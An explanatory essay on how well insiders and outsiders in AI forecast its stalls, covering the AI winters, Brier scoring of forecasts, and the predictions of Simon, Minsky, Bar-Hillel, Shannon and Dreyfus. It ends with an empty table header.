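# Insiders and outsiders as forecasters of AI stagnation

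## What is a stall forecast, and who counts as an insider?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or planning a route. The field took its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and since the 1960s both its builders and its critics have forecast when it would slow down. A stall forecast is a dated statement that AI progress, or support for AI, will slow sharply or stop. Insiders were building AI systems of the kind in question, or directly supervising that work, when they made their forecasts. Outsiders, such as philosophers, journalists and scientists from other disciplines, judged the field without taking part in it. Insiders might have forecast better because they knew the machines, or worse because their salaries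 and reputations depended on the machines' success. Which group did better depends a good deal on what counts as a stall and who counts as an insider.

### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when AI attracts much less funding and interest. Popular histories usually list two, beginning around 1974 and 1987. Before the first, researchers had promised general machine intelligence within a few decades, but their programs solved small demonstration problems and failed on larger ones. In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. The US Congress meanwhile restricted the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), to work with a direct military use. The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written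 rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Companies found the rules expensive to maintain, and the start-ups that sold the tools lost their customers. Between 1987 and 1989 DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million to $31 million, according to figures from the historian Alex Roland cited in Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

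Writers on the history of AI disagree about whether the first winter happened at all. Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, calls the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and writes that the promise of applications kept overall funding up despite the cuts. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that membership of SIGART, the main American interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the darkest years. He argues that any American slowdown hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and that people from those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Muehlhauser (2016) compared the standard histories in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and noted that one leading textbook dates the trouble earlier, starting its "dose of reality" in 1966, when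 the United States stopped paying for machine translation.

Haigh's figures on society membership make it hard to argue that the whole field went through a winter. They do not show that the big laboratories escaped one, because people can join a society while grants are shrinking. A 1970 forecast of cuts at the leading laboratories would have come true, but a forecast of cuts across AI in general probably would not have.

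Accounts of the second AI winter agree that it happened but differ on its length. Nilsson writes that it lasted "only for a season", while Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. Nilsson is referring to the research, which carried on, while Haigh is referring mostly to AI's public standing.

### Busts, plateaus and exhausted methods

A person who says that AI is about to stall may be predicting a bust, which is a collapse of money, firms or public support, or a capability plateau, which is a period when AI systems stop getting much more capable. Either can happen without the other. The person may also mean only that one method is exhausted and that progress will have to come from another.

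Interest in AI can fall while the technology improves, as it did in the 1990s. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Over much the same period, speech recognition went from a 1984 IBM system, which took a mainframe all night to process a sentence, to dictation software for home computers. Researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 banks were using them in cheque-reading machines. Much of this work went by names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning", which is one reason people watching "AI" missed it. Meanwhile, the older approach, based on logic and hand-written rules, had seemed to Nilsson to be "running out of steam".

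A forecaster in 1984 who expected AI to lose its funding was right, and so was one who expected trouble for rule-based programs. One who expected computers to stop improving at recognizing speech or handwriting was wrong, but all three could later claim to have predicted the AI winter.

In the 1970s the mismatch was reversed. SIGART nearly tripled in size, yet the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought that at the end of the decade the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Crevier was talking about general intelligence. Narrower programs did improve, so whether a period counts as a plateau depends heavily on what is being measured.

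### Degrees of closeness

Closeness to the work is a matter of degree. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) draw a scientific controversy as a target. At the centre is the "core-set", often only a dozen or so scientists, whose experiments and theories bear directly on the dispute. The next ring holds the rest of the scientific community, and the outermost ring holds the public. The core-set is distinguished by what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, which American Scientist (2008) explains as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity.

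Forecasts about AI need a finer scale than insider and outsider. The people who build the systems in question are the furthest inside, followed by researchers on rival methods, funding officers, reviewers from other sciences, philosophers and journalists. Rival researchers, funding officers and former practitioners are adjacent experts, somewhere between insider and outsider.

The order towards the outer end is debatable. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism, which would give Lighthill no more authority on AI than any other intelligent citizen. A Physics World reviewer of their later work disagreed. He thought a physicist from a different field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had merely learned to talk like a specialist, because the experience of doing physics carries over. For AI, both views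 may be partly right, since a mathematician has an advantage in judging how fast a search problem grows but no obvious one in judging how people understand language.

Individuals are harder to classify than occupations. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s that answered typed questions about simulated toy blocks. He later said that he had carefully scripted its dialogue, which textbooks reprinted for decades, and that the program was never robust even in its own small world. He left AI to study software design, so he was a former practitioner by the time he criticised the program he had built as an insider. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, published a sceptical assessment of AI in 1987, the year he took charge of the DARPA office that funded such research. Even Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whom most histories describe as the outsider, spent the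 summer of 1961 studying AI research as a consultant to the RAND Corporation. The only workable rule is to classify each forecast by the position its author held at the time.

Having a stake in the outcome is different from being close to the work. Collins and Evans separate what people may contribute as experts from what they may claim as stakeholders, and forecasts call for the same separation. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the "father of expert systems", cofounded three companies and campaigned for massive public investment in the technology. Few people were closer to the work or had more to lose from a stall. A colleague with a secure post and no company could be just as close with much less at risk. If Feigenbaum forecast badly, the reason might be his closeness or his companies, and his case alone is not enough to tell which. Outsiders have stakes too. According to Haigh in Communications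 of the ACM, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

### From an old remark to a testable forecast

Few old remarks about AI can be checked as they stand. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and shows how to extract one from vaguer material. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its Gödel sentence, a certain sentence that refers to itself. As it stands, the argument sets no limit on what a machine might do. The paper reduces it to a modest empirical claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. This claim is more likely to be true because it rules out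 less, but a partisan reader could use the same procedure to make a friend's prediction look better or an opponent's look worse. To guard against this, the paper suggests imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, made the prediction, and seeing whether one's opinion of it changes.

The main questions to ask about a stall forecast are what the person predicted, by when, how confidently, by what mechanism, and what happened. In a 1987 article, for example, Schwartz expected the areas of AI that suited classical algorithmic techniques to progress faster than those that dealt with "deeper problems". He gave no date or probability in the passages that Nilsson quotes. His mechanism was the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply at each step of a search. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, a program faces more than 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, and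 checking them at a billion a second would take over 3,000 years.

DARPA's spending on AI fell, but Schwartz was running the office that made some of the cuts. A doubter who controls the budget is in a good position to make a self-fulfilling forecast. Schwartz had also called brute-force search of the fifteen-tile sliding puzzle "completely infeasible". In 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author reported the best possible solutions to a set of random twenty-four-tile puzzles, using better rules of thumb to guide the search. The combinatorial explosion was real, but researchers could get round it more often than one would expect from Schwartz's numbers.

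Asking about the mechanism also helps avoid giving forecasters credit for luck. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation required intuition and that computers could not have any. American funding for machine translation ended five years later, so his argument looks like a good warning of a bust. But he had mistaken a real weakness in the programs of his day for a limit on computers. In the late 1980s, IBM got impressive translations by using statistics on large amounts of text, without trying to supply intuition.

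### Hindsight and forgotten false alarms

Anyone who grades these forecasts today already knows the outcome, and so is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Baruch Fischhoff described this bias in a 1975 paper. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) says the paper's three experiments showed a "creeping determinism", in which people came to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes one such experiment. Five groups of students read an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and said what probability they would have given to each of four endings. Four of the groups had first been told how the conflict "really" ended, with a different ending for each group. People who have been told an outcome tend to rate it as more foreseeable than people who have to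 guess.

Hindsight bias may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. Still, guarding against the bias takes little effort. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging only what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later clarifications, since people also misremember their own predictions as having been right.

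Even a printed quotation may need checking. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. He later recalled agreeing at the time with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky holding that view dates from 1981, so neither version can be reliably scored as his 1970 forecast.

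Selective memory does more damage because it removes forecasts from the record. A false alarm is a forecast of a stall that did not come within the stated or implied period. People have little reason to reprint false alarms, whereas warnings that came true turn up in later histories. Muehlhauser met a similar problem in a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. About 70 per cent came from three groups of people, and he suspected that searchers with other social contacts would have found a different set. He also noticed that most early AI papers contain nothing about the speed of progress, perhaps because doubters felt less need than optimists to write about it. We cannot assess the forecasts of researchers who expected a slowdown but did not write about it.

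### Scoring forecasts with numbers

Where a forecaster gives probabilities, the Brier score measures how good they were. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

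Suppose the years from 1965 to 2024 are divided into twelve five-year windows, and a stall began in two of them, 1970–74 and 1985–89. A permanent sceptic puts the chance of a stall at 60 per cent in every window. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 in each of the two stall windows and 0.6² = 0.36 in each of the other ten. The average is (2 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36) / 12, or about 0.33. Someone who says one in six every time scores about 0.14. The table adds a complacent forecaster, who never expects a stall, and a discerning one, who says 60 per cent in the two stall windows and 10 per cent in the rest. The last column gives the scores if Haigh is right that only the second winter counts.

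| Forecaster | Two stalls | One stall |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: always 60% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Complacent: always 0% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Base rate: always one in six | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Discerning: 60% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The sceptic predicted both winters but scores worst, behind even the person who predicted neither, because ten false alarms outweigh two hits. Saying one in six each time is a crude form of the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The one-in-six forecast has an unfair advantage in this example, since nobody in 1965 could have known the rate. Only the discerning forecaster shows any ability to tell a dangerous period from a safe one. If closeness to the work improves forecasting at all, it should improve that ability.

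Most historical forecasts came without probabilities, so scoring them takes judgement. Dreyfus wrote in his 1965 RAND paper that "the boundary may be near". A reader could fairly take "may" to mean 50 per cent, or 80 per cent given the tone of the rest of the paper, and "near" to mean five years or twenty. If "near" means five years and no stall came in that time, the squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent and 0.64 for one of 80 per cent.

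## How well did early practitioners foresee the difficulties of the 1960s and 1970s?

Most of AI's founders predicted that machines would do particular things by particular dates. These predictions implied that progress would not stall, since a ten-year deadline leaves little room for a long delay. Other practitioners expected trouble and gave reasons. These doubters were generally better at timing, though the best known of them also said machines would never achieve one goal that they have since achieved.

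### The optimists' deadlines

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who helped found AI, said in a talk that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He made four predictions for the next ten years. Dreyfus (1965) quotes them at the start of his case against the field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

| Simon's prediction for 1967 | By the deadline | Afterwards |
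|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | No; the best program played like a club amateur | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No general acceptance | From the 1980s David Cope's program imitated Bach well enough to divide critics |
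| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | No, though programs influenced research on memory and problem solving | Still not most theories |

Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. His theorem prediction took about as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, which a program proved but a person had posed. The other two are too loosely worded to score with much confidence. Simon gave no probabilities, but if he meant 90 per cent each time and all four failed, his Brier score is 0.81, compared with 0.01 for someone who had said 10 per cent each time.

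Simon had some evidence for his optimism. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. In 1958, after also working on chess, the three wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the problem-solving power they needed. According to Dreyfus, their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

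Newell, Simon's closest collaborator, was much more cautious when he wrote alone. In 1955 he surveyed the mechanisms that a chess program might use and found them too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. In December 1962 he admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent.

Herbert Gelernter of IBM made a shorter-term prediction. He had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, and in 1960 he pointed out that three years earlier most people had not expected such a program to exist by 1960. He added that almost no expert would now dispute that machines would be "proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". They were not doing so in 1963, and Dreyfus called the prediction "totally discredited". Gelernter argued from the doubters' mistake about geometry, which was weak evidence about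 a different kind of problem. His program used a diagram to reject false leads, and number theory has no equally convenient aid.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast should have come true by some point between 1992 and 1997. By then computers could beat grandmasters at chess, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation or make sense of an unfamiliar room. Minsky had been more guarded in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 then, and he died in 2016, before any machine had done so.

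### Famous quotations in context

Some of the best-known examples of early hype look milder in context. Muehlhauser thinks people misread Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was discussing which jobs would go to machines, and he expected people to keep an advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

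Simon's point about comparative advantage softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about machines, because comparative advantage only determines who does a job that both people and machines could do. He introduced his famous sentence with the word "technologically", and as a claim about technology it had proved badly wrong by 1980.

Muehlhauser found other poorly sourced claims. The claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade comes from a book Hans Moravec published in 1988. *Life*'s 1970 quotation from Minsky is disputed. Some early forecasts were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He added that the useful period of partnership between people and computers,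 which he put at 15 years, might be 10 or 500. The early optimists look less foolish without the doubtful quotations, but the forecasts of Simon, Gelernter and Minsky are well documented, and all of them were wrong.

### The box in the pen

The most detailed warning came from machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel started work on it at MIT in 1951, and by his own account was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it in June 1952. Six years later, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full time and cost about three million dollars a year. He visited nearly all the major American groups in the autumn of 1958, then argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that the field had misread its early success. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but these were "just the simplest ones".

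Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to explain the mistake. A Russian sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because many of the words have more than one meaning. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain. The job seems almost finished, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 per cent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80 per cent, and thought that a small part of it would never be solved.

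Bar-Hillel's example of such a hard case is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer to determine" this. The dictionary lists both meanings, and the sentence is grammatical with either.

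Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving translation computers the knowledge they lacked. He replied that a computer would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would fall short, since people know far more than they could ever have stored. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. He granted that a machine might make such inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

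Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". "Fully automatic" meant without a human editor, and "high quality" meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. Elsewhere in the same work he wrote more cautiously of "the foreseeable future", and his conclusion did not cover machines that learn. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) was firmer, writing that machine output would "never approach that of qualified human translators" and that talk of using learning machines was premature at best.

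For several decades, Bar-Hillel was right that machines could not translate well without knowledge of the world. The United States cut off funding for machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966, and in 1995 the translation researcher Macklovitch still took Bar-Hillel's argument to show an "inescapable need for extra-linguistic knowledge". *The Box is in the Pen* (He et al., 2020) tested neural translation systems on ambiguities that take common sense to resolve, and the systems got about 60 per cent of them right.

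Machine translation has since improved enough to refute Bar-Hillel's claim that high quality was unattainable "altogether". At WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, expert annotators mark errors in both human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that a human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the best system beat the human translation in all three pairs. The human translations contained many errors, but Bar-Hillel's standard was an average qualified translator, so the result still counts against him.

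The 2024 texts may have been fairly easy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the organisers used harder texts the next year and gave the systems whole documents to translate. That limits how far the 2024 result extends, but a claim about every imaginable program still fails.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly supposed that somebody would have to write it down. Today's systems pick up much of it by training on text, so they depend on the learning he had set aside and on the statistics he had warned his colleagues against overrating. He deserves more credit for warning that smooth, grammatical output with occasional errors would be dangerous, because readers would have few clues that anything was wrong.

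He was also too hopeful about the alternative he favoured. In 1960 he thought that translation centres combining computers with human editors could compete on cost within three to five years. Two years later he wrote that no such combination was economically feasible, and that none was likely to become feasible soon unless researchers paid more attention to the approach.

Bar-Hillel may not count as an insider. Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, quotes his remark that he "never wrote a program for MT". He had left MIT in 1953, and by the time of his 1960 survey he led three part-time assistants in Jerusalem who worked purely on theory, which made him closer to an adjacent expert. He had doubted that accurate translation could be fully automatic as early as *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), so he was not newly disillusioned in 1960.

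People who were building systems disagreed with him. Margaret Masterman, who led a translation group in Cambridge, replied to his argument before it appeared in print (Masterman 1959). She took three of his awkward example sentences, proposed finding and addressing what they had in common, and defended the more modest aim of reasonably idiomatic automatic translation.

### Caution from within

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and had written an early paper on programming a computer to play chess. Muehlhauser quotes two of his statements at length. In a 1961 panel discussion, Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had "met with but qualified success". He said computers were good at long calculations but bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages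 would need a new design, in which each function was spread over many components and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a design might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

Shannon's description of how the computation would be organised fits modern neural networks fairly well, since no single weight in them stands for a word or a rule. He was less accurate about the machine it would need, because he was thinking of new hardware and today's networks run on digital chips.

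In 1963 he assessed each approach. He thought translation had produced only mediocre results, and that the next step would probably require some primitive grasp of meaning, which "may take some time and significant innovation". He expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb. He did not expect much that was spectacular from artificial neurons for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in brain research. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

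Most of Shannon's forecast holds up well. Neural networks did not return to prominence until the mid-1980s, a little over twenty years later, and they did so because of a better training method, not a discovery about the brain. His prediction about rules of thumb is harder to judge. Expert systems relied on them and were selling well by 1983, but "remarkable" could mean almost anything. He did not predict an AI winter or funding cuts. His advantage over Simon was that he gave each approach its own timetable and said which problems he did not know how to solve.

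Drew McDermott, who had trained at MIT and built AI programs himself, criticized how his colleagues worked in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he described the field as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He made fun of what he called wishful mnemonics, where a programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND and soon believes that it understands something. He suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He also objected to researchers who described a preliminary version of a program, promised a better one and moved on, so nobody learned why the first had failed.

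These habits would help explain how able people came to overestimate their own programs. But McDermott did not predict a stall, and he was writing after the cuts of the early 1970s, so his paper is better evidence of candour than of foresight.

### Did the loud optimists speak for the field?

In 1973 Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The respondents estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. In Muehlhauser's version of the results, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50 years.

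*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives different figures for the same poll: 1 per cent for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for longer. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, the shares are 29 per cent for twenty years or less, 31 for fifty and 40 for longer, which is close to the first version.

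No machine had matched an adult in every ability by 1992 or 2022, twenty and fifty years after the poll, so the largest group made the best forecast. More than a quarter of respondents were far too optimistic, although they had fifteen years to learn from Simon's mistakes. Simon and Minsky were among the more optimistic members of their profession in 1972, but others shared their optimism.

The poll does not show what researchers thought in 1957 or 1965. It also did not measure how confident people were, and Michie ran a leading AI laboratory, which may have affected whom he asked. The best evidence for the earlier years is patchy and comes mostly from machine translation. Bar-Hillel found in 1958 that many groups still considered full automation a sensible goal, although most had accepted, "sometimes very reluctantly", that it would not come soon. Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington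 was more hopeful. He believed the remaining linguistic problems would not take very long to solve, and in August 1957 he promised a device within about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. In 1962, those who thought machines would never match a good translator were still, in Bar-Hillel's words, a "small but apparently growing minority". The typical translation researcher of about 1960 seems to have been more hopeful than Bar-Hillel but less hopeful than Reifler.

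The 1961 panel shows a similar spread of opinion in AI. Shannon described a friend's chart that arranged computer scientists by how far they believed machines could think, from those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule to those who saw something close to a mind. The friend had put Shannon "a little left of center", slightly towards the believers.

John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, opened by saying that he was no expert on computers, then listed their limitations. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Nobody seems to have settled the bet on a 704, but ordinary scanners could read print by the time Pierce died in 2002.

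Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he could easily have become an optimist. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot know, and hindsight could easily bias such a guess. Still, it is a plausible account of how a few confident people could shape the reputation of a divided field.

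By the late 1970s some of that confidence had gone. In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The range honestly reflected his uncertainty, but it was so wide that almost nothing that happened in his lifetime could have proved it wrong.

### Pessimism about a rival method

Minsky was an optimist about AI, but not about neural networks. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the learning machines that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Rosenblatt had said that such machines would soon recognise images and beat people at chess. Minsky had built a neural network machine himself in 1951, but by the 1960s he was committed to programs that manipulated symbols. He therefore judged neural networks as an adjacent expert, a former practitioner whose own approach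 now competed with them for money and students.

A perceptron takes evidence from a set of simple detectors, multiplies each piece by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The four cases require:

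- neither input on: 0 ≤ *θ*
- only the first on: *w*₁ > *θ*
- only the second on: *w*₂ > *θ*
- both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so the fourth line cannot hold and no choice of weights will work.

A detector that looked at both inputs at once would solve this small problem, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture a single detector has to look at. They proved that to tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even, at least one detector must look at every point. Rearranging the points doesn't change the answer, so one can average the perceptron's total over all rearrangements. If no detector looks at more than *k* points, this average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points. In a picture of *n* points, the answer flips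 *n* times as that number rises from 0 to *n*. The polynomial must therefore cross the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*, so *k* must be as large as *n*. They also showed that deciding whether a figure is in one piece requires detectors that look at more and more points as the picture grows.

These theorems are still true, but they apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute functions that these machines could not, but they did not know whether anyone could train such networks. Minsky and Papert had no proof on this question. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to many layers would be sterile, though they said the question deserved research. In 1971 they told their funders that a type of network with an extra layer could probably "do little more than can a low order perceptron".

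That was a reasonable working forecast for about fifteen years, because there was no widely known method for training the deeper networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues popularised a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, a procedure known as gradient descent.

*Perceptrons* may have helped fulfill its own forecast, which concerned only neural networks and was made while the rest of AI was growing. According to the textbook account that Muehlhauser cites, money for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book. Minsky and Papert later replied that research had faded because no one could improve on Rosenblatt's learning rule. Both explanations could be partly true, and the order of events does not distinguish between them.

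Minsky and Papert's 1988 forecast is harder to excuse. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, published two years after Rumelhart's results, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969 and predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail on large problems. Large networks trained this way now outscore human translators.

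## Was Hubert Dreyfus right that AI was stagnating?

The best-known forecast of the 1960s that AI would stall came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, issued his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in December 1965. In it, he argued that AI research had stalled and that digital computers would not take it much further. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that hardly a paragraph was free of "technical nonsense". Dreyfus's view of language and perception held up for several decades, but he was proved wrong about chess within about two years, and digital computers eventually took AI much further than he had predicted.

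### The evidence of 1965

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that the first three each had a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He admitted that pattern recognition had never had such a success.

In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that programs now used a full-sized board, though they played badly. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves rated the three main chess programs, including their own, as "mediocre". Checkers programs had done better, and one by Arthur Samuel of IBM had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Dreyfus attributed this to the rules of checkers, which give a player fewer moves to choose from and make captures compulsory, so a program can look further ahead.

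The main problem-solving program was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), which compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river, and others about as hard. Dreyfus knew of no progress on the problems that Newell had admitted in 1962 were unsolved. He also pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang had taken under five minutes to prove all 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had tried on the Logic Theorist, without using the rules of thumb that Simon considered central to human thought.

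Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, now called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for full automation. His laboratory had dropped Russian to study English syntax.

Pattern-recognition programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but people usually had to specify which features to look for. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who surveyed this work, wrote that no program could generate its own features and that they could "barely guess" how to change this. Dreyfus thought they had misjudged the problem. A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler did generate its own features, but he thought it still just worked rigidly through a list. Selfridge and Neisser were closer to right, because neural networks that learn their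 own features from examples later solved much of the problem.

Most of this evidence came from people who built programs. Newell or Simon wrote or co-wrote 13 of the 43 works in Dreyfus's bibliography, and he said he measured failure "solely against the expectations of those working in the field". Dreyfus added the inference that the difficulties had a common cause and would not go away. Papert objected to this inference, complaining that Newell and Simon had reported technical problems with particular programs and that Dreyfus had simply declared them obstacles for all possible programs.

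### What people do and programs did not

Dreyfus thought the common cause was that programs lacked three human ways of handling information. He called the first "fringe consciousness". A chess player thinking aloud for an experiment began by noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions before a move, so he can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's attention, had drawn him to it. He called this "zeroing in". Programs could do only the deliberate calculation that followed, which he called "counting out".

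The second was the ability to tell the essential from the accidental. When Newell and Simon compared the steps of GPS with the remarks of a person solving the same logic problem, they found five discrepancies. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which nothing in GPS could do. Before running a related program that made plans, the researchers had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that by doing this sorting they had done the intelligent part of the job themselves. If a second program did the sorting, it would need its own way of telling what was essential, and so on without end.

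The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People interpret the phrase only as precisely as the situation requires. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to settle the meaning of every word, but that each meaning depends on the others, which makes the process circular. He thought that recognising a complicated pattern took all three abilities. Someone can tell that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without being able to list any features that all Cézannes share.

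These examples describe how people think, and a machine might get the same results in another way. Dreyfus accepted this, and wrote that he could not say how close clever rules of thumb might come to human performance. He therefore also argued about which information a program would have to consider. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people also leave out most such facts, and sometimes do worse than other people as a result.

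Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought that digital computers could handle two of them.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
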